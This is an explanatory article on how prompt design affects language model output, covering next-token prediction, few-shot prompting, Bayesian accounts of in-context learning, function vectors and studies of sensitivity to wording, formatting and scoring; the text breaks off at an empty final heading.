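# How prompt design changes what large language models produce: chain-of-thought, least-to-most and related prompting effects

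## What a prompt is and how a language model uses it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer, including instructions, examples, documents and the question itself. Prompt design means choosing that text. It needs no retraining, so anyone who can type can do it, and changing a few words sometimes alters whether the answer is right, how much reasoning the model writes out, or its tone.

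The word "prompt" once had a narrower meaning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used it only for "llama" in the line "Translate English to French: llama", and called the rest a task description. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls the entire text the prompt, and this is now the usual meaning.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

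Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The splits do not always fall where a reader would expect. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number 1854, which consists of two tokens, "185" and "4".

The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

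Take the question "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" and suppose that the model answers by writing out the sums. Some of the steps, slightly simplified, look like this:

| Text the model receives | Token it adds |
|---|---|
| the question | 3 |
| the question, then "3" | × |
| the question, then "3 ×" | 4 |
| the question, then "3 × 4 =" | 12 |
| the question, then "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 =" | 7 |

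By the last row, the model no longer has to multiply, because the 12 is already in its input. A model that began with "7" would have had to work out the answer from the question alone. Researchers call that direct answering, and they call the written intermediate steps a chain of thought. Writing out steps can also do harm, because if the model had written 14 instead of 12, the 14 would have become part of its input.

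In symbols, let x be the prompt and let y be an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the probability of the whole answer as a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt x appears in every factor, so changing it can shift the probability of every token in the answer. The model's weights determine how it computes each probability from the text to the right of the bar. Unlike retraining, rewriting the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the input to this calculation.

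A user sees one sample from p(y | x). The software can choose the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the random draws are. With random draws, the same prompt can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a single answer from each of two prompts is weak evidence about which prompt is better.

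### The parts of a prompt

Most of the prompt behind a commercial chatbot comes from someone other than the user. Imagine a bicycle-hire shop, Harbour Cycles, with an assistant on its website. A customer types six words, and the model receives all of this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "You answer customers of Harbour Cycles. Use only the price list. Reply in one sentence." |
| Exemplar | A sample question about hiring a child's bike for two days, with the answer "That costs 16 euros." |
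| Document | The price list: 15 euros a day for an adult's bike, 8 euros for a child's |
| Conversation history | An earlier message in which the customer mentioned a party of two adults, and the assistant's reply |
| Question | "What would three days cost us?" |

The answer is 90 euros, and no single part of the prompt is enough to produce it. Without the history, "us" could mean any number of people. Without the price list, the model would have to rely on whatever its weights encode about bicycle hire prices. The sum would probably still be right without the exemplar, but the form of the reply might change.

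The system prompt is the part of the prompt that a developer or deployer places before the user's messages. An exemplar is a solved example that shows the model what the prompt's writer wants. The software around the model, called the harness, puts the parts together, often using a template with slots for the document and the question. It must also resend the conversation history with each new message, because the model's weights do not change during a chat and so cannot store earlier messages. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, but the whole sequence is the single x in the formula above. If a model gives its system prompt priority over a user's message, it does so because of its training.

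### Pretraining, instruction tuning and reasoning models

Training happens in stages, and how a model responds to a prompt depends on which stages it has been through. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. A model with only this training continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question if that is the most likely continuation on a web page.

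Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a model on responses that people had written, then had people rank its outputs and trained it towards the kind they preferred. Human raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers noted that the untuned GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks but needed more careful prompting. Advice from 2020 or 2021 about how to word prompts often addressed a difficulty that tuning has since reduced.

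A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. In this training, the model produces many attempts, and the better-scoring ones are made more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a bare version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero was rewarded only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. During training, its chains of thought grew longer and began to include rechecks of earlier steps, while its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek still used a prompt, placing every training question in a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer.

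### Few-shot and zero-shot prompting

Until 2020, the usual way to make a language model do a particular task was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of that task. According to Brown and colleagues, this took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task and produced a separate set of weights each time. Their paper introduced GPT-3 and tested how far a prompt could replace fine-tuning, with the model's weights left unchanged. In few-shot prompting, they put as many exemplars before the question as would fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. One-shot prompting used a single exemplar, and zero-shot prompting used only an instruction in plain language.

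On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no exemplars, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned model that also worked without looking anything up had reached 60.5%. On Natural Questions, whose questions require finer detail, exemplars raised GPT-3's score from 14.6% to 29.9%, but a fine-tuned model still led with 36.6%. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 itself, so these results compare a very large prompted model with much smaller fine-tuned ones, and part of GPT-3's performance is due to its size. They still showed that one set of weights could handle many tasks, and that writing a prompt was enough to get a passable result on a new one. GPT-3 has long been superseded, but people still use language models this way.

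GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, show what exemplars can contribute. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a model that merely continues text also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank and included several exemplars in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4%. With only one exemplar, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none. They guessed that the model needed several exemplars to recognise the pattern.

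This ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to the weights is called in-context learning. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learning" may be the wrong word, since the examples may only indicate which of the model's existing skills the task requires. There are competing theories of how in-context learning works inside the model.

Exemplars also differ in whether they show the working or only the result. *Foundations of Large Language Models* illustrates this with a problem in which Jack has 7 apples, eats 2, receives 5 and gives away 3. The model answers 10 with no exemplar, 12 after an exemplar that states only a result, and the correct 7 after one that includes its working. Including the working in exemplars is the idea behind chain-of-thought prompting.

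### How researchers score a prompt

A prompting experiment compares a new prompt with a baseline prompt on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers run the same model on the same questions with each prompt and report the difference in the share of correct answers, in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 66% is six percentage points, but it is also a 10% increase in the number of correct answers, and summaries sometimes quote the larger figure.

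Before researchers can score a model's output, they have to find the final answer in it, a step called answer extraction. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example of a model asked to label a message as hate speech or not, which may reply with the bare label, with "It's hate speech", or with a sentence of explanation. Researchers extract the answer with a text-matching rule or a second language model. A rule has to suit the prompt. In the example of Ana's pens, a rule that takes the first number in the output returns 3 and marks a correct solution wrong, while a rule that takes the last number returns 7. A new prompt can therefore raise a model's score just by putting the answer where the rule looks for it. Sprague and colleagues guarded against this by adjusting the extraction rule for each model and dataset until it failed to find an answer in only a few outputs. On multiple-choice tests,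 researchers can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3.

GSM8K is the benchmark that appears most often in research on reasoning prompts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. She sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72. Only the final number is scored, so a model can be marked correct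 even if its reasoning is faulty.

Small differences in GSM8K scores are somewhat unreliable. One percentage point is about ten test problems, and a score near 60% on a thousand problems has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. GSM8K's makers also had contractors solve the problems again, and 1.7% still produced disagreement after a round of repairs, so the highest realistic score is a little below 100%.

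The date of a GSM8K result matters even more. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning runs that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights to reach 80%, more than fifty thousand times the size of GPT-3. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported that a model of 1.3 billion weights reached 68.2% after fine-tuning on synthetic problems, and that small models passed 80% when a second model judged candidate solutions. A prompt could add tens of points in 2022 because the model failed most of the problems without it. Strong current models fail too few problems for a prompt to add that much.

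The 2021 paper also contains an early hint of why written steps attracted so much attention. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the final answer directly. That difference came from training, and researchers later tested how much of it a prompt alone could produce.

That research addresses three questions. The first is why changing a prompt's wording affects a model's answers as much as it does, even though the weights stay the same. The second is what prompts that call for structured reasoning achieve, and on which tasks and models. The third is whether a developer who rewrites the system prompt of a model already in use has made an update that should be recorded, as a change of weights would be. Harbour Cycles' customers could get different answers after either kind of change and couldn't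 tell which had happened.

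## How a prompt changes the output of a model whose weights stay fixed

A model with fixed weights performs the same calculation on every prompt, so the output changes because the input does. This doesn't explain why a few solved examples can make a general text predictor translate, why the examples can work even when their answers are wrong, or why rewording a prompt without changing its meaning sometimes changes the result. Some researchers describe the calculation in terms of probability, while others look for the parts of the network that carry it out, so more than one explanation can be true.

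### Task inference

Models train on recognisable kinds of text, such as recipes, biographies and exam papers. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer from the earlier words which kind of document it is processing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that few-shot prompting relies on the same ability. In the paper's example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Biographies often go from a name to a nationality, so the examples indicate that pattern and make "Polish" the likely next word.

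As a formula, the probability of an answer y given a prompt x is a weighted average over the tasks that the prompt might be setting:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | task, x) × p(task | x), summed over all tasks

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(task | x) is proportional to how common the task was in training multiplied by how well the task predicts the text of the prompt. The proposal is that training on next-token prediction produces a network whose outputs come close to this calculation, although nobody programs it in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" inference, meaning that the network learns the rule once, during pretraining, and does not explicitly run Bayes' rule when it answers.

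Suppose a prompt contains the exemplar "2, 2 → 4" and ends with "3, 5 →". The task could be addition or multiplication. Suppose also that addition starts with a probability of 75%, and that under either task the model gives a probability of 90% to that task's result and 2% to the other's. The first exemplar fits both tasks equally well, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 for addition. A second exemplar, "3, 2 → 6", is 45 times as probable under multiplication (90% against 2%), so adding it changes the odds to 15 to 1 for multiplication.

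| Exemplars | Addition | Multiplication | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 → 4 | 75% | 25% | 68% | 24% |
| 2, 2 → 4 and 3, 2 → 6 | 6% | 94% | 7.5% | 84.5% |

One more exemplar reverses the answer, although it contains no information about 3 and 5 in particular.

Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor would behave like this for a certain kind of artificial text. As exemplars accumulate, its answers become as good as possible, provided each exemplar adds more evidence about the task than the unnatural jumps between exemplars obscure. They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of such text, built from five underlying patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars. Exemplars did not help when the training text had only one pattern, which left nothing to infer, or when the prompt used a pattern absent from training. In some settings,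 accuracy was lower with a few exemplars than with none, as it was for GPT-3 on LAMBADA. The researchers suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interferes at first.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Evidence about those prompts has to come from real models, and it is mixed.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exemplars in which a character with a particular personality answered yes-or-no questions. If each exemplar multiplies the odds, the chance of an answer in character should rise slowly, then steeply, then level off as exemplars are added. It did, and their formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Activation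 steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, had the same effect as changing the starting odds. The fit is a little less impressive because the formula has four adjustable constants. One of them makes later exemplars count for less than earlier ones, whereas in the arithmetic example above a tenth exemplar of the same kind would count as much as the first.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked instead for behavior that would contradict the Bayesian account. Suppose a model receives the results of 50 coin flips and predicts the next one, then generates further flips itself and predicts again. A Bayesian system's prediction, averaged over many such runs, would not change, because the flips it generates contain no new information. Most models passed this test when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception,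 but more models' average predictions drifted when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed even on a short sequence.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This seems right if the claim is taken exactly, at least for the models and artificial tasks they tested. Their result is still compatible with the looser claim that a prompt shifts weight among tasks from the model's training, since that doesn't require the model to generate a hundred coin flips without drifting.

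### What exemplars convey

If exemplars mainly help a model to identify a familiar task, perhaps their answers need not be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They scored each of six models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, in two ways, and count these as 12 models. Each model answered with no exemplars, with 16 correct ones, and with 16 that had randomly drawn labels. Performance was between 0 and 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

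Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the exemplars' inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers. So the exemplars helped by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed, and the layout of input followed by label helped too. The theory of Xie and colleagues is compatible with this, since in their proof both the inputs and the labels carry evidence about the task.

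Results with random labels don't show that models ignore the labels, because when there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance and the rest don't point to any alternative rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test. They swapped every label in the exemplars for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, but still marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped exemplars would score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed them. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

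They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so a model had to work out from the exemplars what each label meant. Large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion weights, but well above chance with 540 billion.

Size alone cannot fully explain a model's ability to override what it learned in training. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that this ability emerges with size, but they classed every GPT-3 model as small because all of them behaved alike, although the largest has 175 billion weights. Training also matters, since the versions of PaLM that Google had instruction-tuned never fell below chance on swapped labels, while the untuned versions fell as low as 31%. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, so the effect must depend on the kind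 of tuning. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols restored the ability to follow swapped labels, even though that training included none.

Later results for small models conflict. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned swapped labels on reading comprehension tasks. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the swapped labels on two sets of film reviews only 52% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The "override rate" of exactly zero that *Semantic Anchors* also stresses was guaranteed, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. It seems safest to assume that whether a model follows swapped labels depends on the model and the task,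 with no fixed size threshold.

### Function vectors

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the final hidden state of the last token determines the next-token probabilities. Whatever the exemplars contribute must therefore reach that last position. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a compact form of it there and showed that it could stand in for the exemplars. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion weights, they proceeded as follows:

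1. They ran the model on many prompts with exemplars of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. At the last token they recorded the output of each of the 448 attention heads, and averaged it over the prompts.
2. They shuffled the answers in the exemplars so that no consistent task remained, and ran the model again.
3. During this run they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head and for many tasks.
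4. They took the ten heads with the largest effect and added together those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the task's function vector.
5. They gave the model a new word with no exemplars, and added the function vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers.

Without exemplars, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right across six simple tasks, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. For a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions the model could answer with ten exemplars, so these figures measure how much of the exemplars' effect the vector reproduced. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J supplied the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time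 with it.

Adding the vector in a late layer had little effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer itself. Most of the tasks, such as naming a country's capital, had one-word answers, and a long set of instructions may not compress into a vector as well.

If models weigh up tasks as Xie and colleagues proposed, the weights p(task | x) might be visible in the hidden states. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for them in small transformers they had trained on artificial sequences, such as the rolls of one of three biased dice. After a few rolls, the hidden state was a mixture of the three dice's task vectors (another name for vectors that encode a task in this way), and the proportions closely tracked the exact Bayesian probabilities of each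 die. When the researchers replaced this mixture with one they chose, the model's predictions moved towards those the new mixture implied.

Yan and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As they added up to 128 statements by one of three characters, the share of that character's vector rose from one third to 0.95. This is weaker evidence than the dice results because they only observed the pretrained models, without intervening in them. The method also broke down on sequences of nested brackets, where predicting the next symbol can require the entire history. They do not establish which natural text has a simple enough structure for the method to work.

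### Why rewording can matter when the meaning stays the same

"Please answer the following question" and "Please address the following question" ask for the same thing, but they contain different tokens, so the model computes different hidden states and output probabilities. Training on next-token prediction does not require these probabilities to match. Task inference also gives a reason for them to differ, because wording is evidence about the kind of document the prompt belongs to. For example, carelessly typed questions may tend to precede different answers than carefully typed ones.

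A small difference in the probabilities at the start can also lead to a large difference in the output. Suppose that, for the question about Ana's pens, one wording gives a 51% probability of opening with the sum and 49% of opening with a bare number, and another wording reverses these figures. Software that always picks the most probable token will choose a different opening for each wording. Because the model continues from that opening, the first wording will produce a worked solution and the second an unexplained answer.

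Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain the initial difference with a Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a complicated function near a point by a straight line. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two wordings produce at some layer, and let g be the gradient, which measures how steeply the log probability of a token y changes as h₀ changes. Then, approximately:

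log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The size of the right-hand side is at most the length of g times the distance between h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models of up to 4 billion weights, using 12 templates that word the same questions differently. In a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but their product still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They explain prompt sensitivity by proposing that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which makes it hard to keep the difference in the output near zero.

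The argument has several weak points. A straight-line approximation is reliable only over short distances. Liu and Chu justify using one on the grounds that prompts with similar meanings are close together, but then find that the hidden states of such prompts end up far apart. The product is also only an upper bound, so the actual difference can be small even when the product is large. If the change in the hidden state is at right angles to the gradient, the approximation gives a difference of zero at any distance. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too, because Liu and Chu rescaled its vectors to the same length before measuring distances but did not do this for the language models. Some of the growth from 0 to 70 could therefore reflect longer vectors in later layers.

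Their intervention is more persuasive. They ran one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other wording, and let the model finish. On one set of science questions, the two wordings differed by an average of 2.49 in the log probability that a 4-billion-weight Qwen model gave the right answer, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers reduced this gap to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 respectively. Differences in the hidden state therefore cause differences in the output, as expected. The remaining gap of 0.73 is still a factor of about two, probably because later layers can draw on the earlier tokens, whose hidden states continue to differ.

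The analysis covers only the next token, so it does not measure how a changed token affects the rest of an answer. It also does not predict which of two equivalent wordings will score better, so for now researchers have to test that by experiment.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

A prompt can elicit an ability that the model's weights already make possible, or it can teach the model a rule or fact that it did not have. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) makes a similar distinction for exemplars. In "task recognition", the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, even if they are paired incorrectly. In "task learning", it picks up a new rule from the pairs. The random-label results show task recognition, while a model that follows swapped labels or works out what "foo" means is doing at least some task learning.

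The same model can both recognize familiar tasks and learn new ones from context. When Yan and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that holds the task vectors, their dice model lost all of its gain from context on dice that were common in training, but only 12% of its gain on new dice. Removing a different part eliminated 4% of the gain on the common dice and 96% on the new ones. Models trained on few dice tended to treat a new die as a mixture of the training dice, while models trained on many could estimate its bias from the rolls. This may be why the networks of Xie and colleagues, which were trained on five patterns, failed on unfamiliar ones. In language models, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes recognition and learning to different attention heads.

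Most practical prompts both give the model new information and draw on abilities it already has. The price list in the Harbour Cycles prompt gives the model the price of a bicycle, but the ability to do the arithmetic has to come from its weights. The model can use what it learns from a prompt only while that material remains in the prompt, although some theorists describe the prompt's effect as a temporary change to the weights.

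An instruction to work step by step contains no arithmetic, so if it raises a model's score on word problems, the model must already have been able to do the sums. But a low score with one prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. For example, GPT-J almost never gave the opposite of a word when it received the word alone, but adding a single vector was often enough to make it do so.

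## How much wording, format and order change the score

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by changing a prompt without changing the task and recording how much the score changes. They reorder the exemplars, change the punctuation, rephrase the instructions or rewrite the question. They report differences from under one percentage point to more than 70. Much of that range comes from what they changed, how they scored the answers, and whether they looked at the average prompt or the worst one.

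### Exemplar order and formatting

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave an early example of how much exemplar order can matter in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They tested GPT-3 on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews to be labeled positive or negative. Depending on the order of the exemplars, its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

Part of the cause was that the model was biased towards certain labels regardless of the review. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) lists the biases that Zhao and colleagues identified: the model favoured the most frequent label among the exemplars, the label of the last exemplar, and words that are common in general. Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", then corrected for it. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 70% for "N/A" and 60% for a real review.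 Dividing each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A" gives 60/70 for positive and 40/30 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative.

Formatting can matter as much as order. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) developed FormatSpread, a method that varies details such as separators, capital letters and spacing and measures the gap between the best and worst format. The largest gap they found was 76 percentage points, but typical gaps were much smaller. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, GPT-3.5's median gap was 6.4 points across 53 tasks and 320 formats, although its largest was 56. The gap also tends to widen as researchers try more formats, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a user should expect.

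Even a single character can have a large effect. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between exemplars, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and CommonsenseQA. The gaps between the best and worst separator, in percentage points, were as follows:

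| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The larger Llama model's scores were not reliably steadier than the smaller one's. The benchmark affected how much scores varied at least as much as the model did, and most of the gaps on ARC-Challenge were modest.

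Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism using a task in which the model must find a key in a list and return the value next to it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. With line breaks, the model's attention score for the right key was 25% higher than with spaces. A line break probably makes it easier to tell where one example ends. It is also by far the most common of these separators in the instruction-tuning data the researchers examined.

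GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, from 33.0% with question marks as the separator to 78.6% with "@". Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, and the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. The scoring may have contributed to the gap. OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities Su and colleagues needed, so they used a text-matching rule to extract GPT-4o's answers. They had to replace their first rule because it extracted answers incorrectly.

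### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring rules that mark a correct answer wrong when only its form has changed. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. They compared the usual automatic scoring with the verdicts of another language model, which saw the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response.

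On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the answers instead, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005.

The usual scoring method for this benchmark compares the probabilities of the answer options and ignores whether the model would have begun its response with one of them. If the model would have written "The correct answer is B", the bare letters may all have tiny probabilities, and their ranking may mean little. Answer extraction can fail just as badly. In an extreme case, extraction alone moved a score from 3.0% to 86.9%. Scoring without a judge can still work. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as with a judge.

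The judge also made rankings more consistent across templates. A rank correlation of 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the average correlation for four open models from 0.15 with the usual scoring to 0.50. On ARC-Challenge, where the same models were also compared under both methods, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Adding three stronger commercial models brought the judge's correlation on GPQA Diamond to 0.90, but this figure is not comparable with the 0.15 because those models are easy to rank above the rest.

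A judge is itself a prompted language model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two equivalent wordings of a judging prompt produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easier task of only comparing an answer with a correct one. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, and a second judge model gave nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge.

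A later experiment suggests that the scoring method explains much of the sensitivity to wording on some tasks and almost none on others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions in five wordings. They compared the probabilities of the option letters first at the start of the response, then after adding "ANSWER:" to the prompt. The addition reduced the median effect of wording on the gap between two models from 25 points to 5 on questions about graphs (networks of points and links), but changed almost nothing on questions about molecules and music.

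### Rewording the problem itself

Hua and colleagues changed only the text around each question. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions themselves, using a system called BenchDrift. One language model rewrote 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. It changed active sentences to passive, substituted names, reordered paragraphs, added a persona such as a chef, or broke the problem into smaller questions. A second model discarded rewritings that changed the correct answer. Eight open models then answered every remaining version at temperature 0, and a third model judged their answers.

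Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as written. Its score was only 38.2% when it had to solve the original and every rewording of a problem to get credit, and 99.2% when solving any one version was enough. Thakur and colleagues call these the worst and best cases.

The worst case would fall steeply even if wording had no systematic effect. Suppose that a model answers each version of a problem correctly with probability p, and that its errors are independent. The probability that it gets all k versions right is pᵏ. This is an illustration, not a model of the experiment:

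| Accuracy on each version | 1 version | 5 versions | 13 versions | 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 51% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 88% | 82% |

Thakur and colleagues report an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem across the three benchmarks, with more for MMLU than for GSM8K, but elsewhere put the number at roughly 13. If Phi-4 had an independent 93.4% chance of answering each version correctly, it would get the original and all 13 rewordings right about 38% of the time (0.934¹⁴). This is close to its worst-case score of 38.2%, though partly by luck, since the exact count for GSM8K is uncertain. The match still means that the worst-case score alone is no evidence that some wordings are harder than others.

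The best case can overstate a model's ability. Someone guessing at random among MMLU's four options would be right at least once in 20 independent tries more than 99% of the time. Thakur and colleagues interpret a success on a rewording as a capability that the original wording hid, but on multiple-choice questions some of these successes must be lucky guesses.

There is evidence that the effects of rewording are systematic. The damage depended on the kind of rewording. Breaking a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding blank space did so for 11.7%. The same rewordings tended to do the most damage across the eight models tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. When the researchers shuffled the labels for the four broad types of rewording within each problem 2,000 times, no shuffle produced differences between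 the types as large as the real ones. Independent random errors would not produce these patterns.

The result still depends on how many rewordings are tested. In an analysis with about 13 rewordings per problem, 67.2% of problems had at least one that changed the verdict. Testing a single rewording chosen at random would have revealed a change in only 30% of these, or about a fifth of all problems. If each rewording independently had a one-in-five chance of changing the verdict, at least one of 13 would have changed it for about 95% of problems. The actual 67.2% is lower, which implies that the changes are concentrated in some problems, while others get the same verdict however they are worded.

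Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings, so it is hard to tell how many preserved the problem. One of their examples asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The version that breaks it into smaller questions omits the books' measurements, at least in the abridged form the paper prints, and Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. If the full version omits them too, Phi-4 was right. When the researchers used other models to write, check and judge the rewordings, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. That is still a large share, but it shows that the size of the result depends partly on which models do this work.

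The score for Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models, also looks wrong. It solved 48.0% of the original GSM8K problems in this experiment, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured 95% for the same model with its thinking mode off. In another of the paper's examples, it failed a version that spelled out how to add the price of four apples to that of two oranges. Something other than arithmetic, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably lowered its score.

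### Stable averages and changed answers

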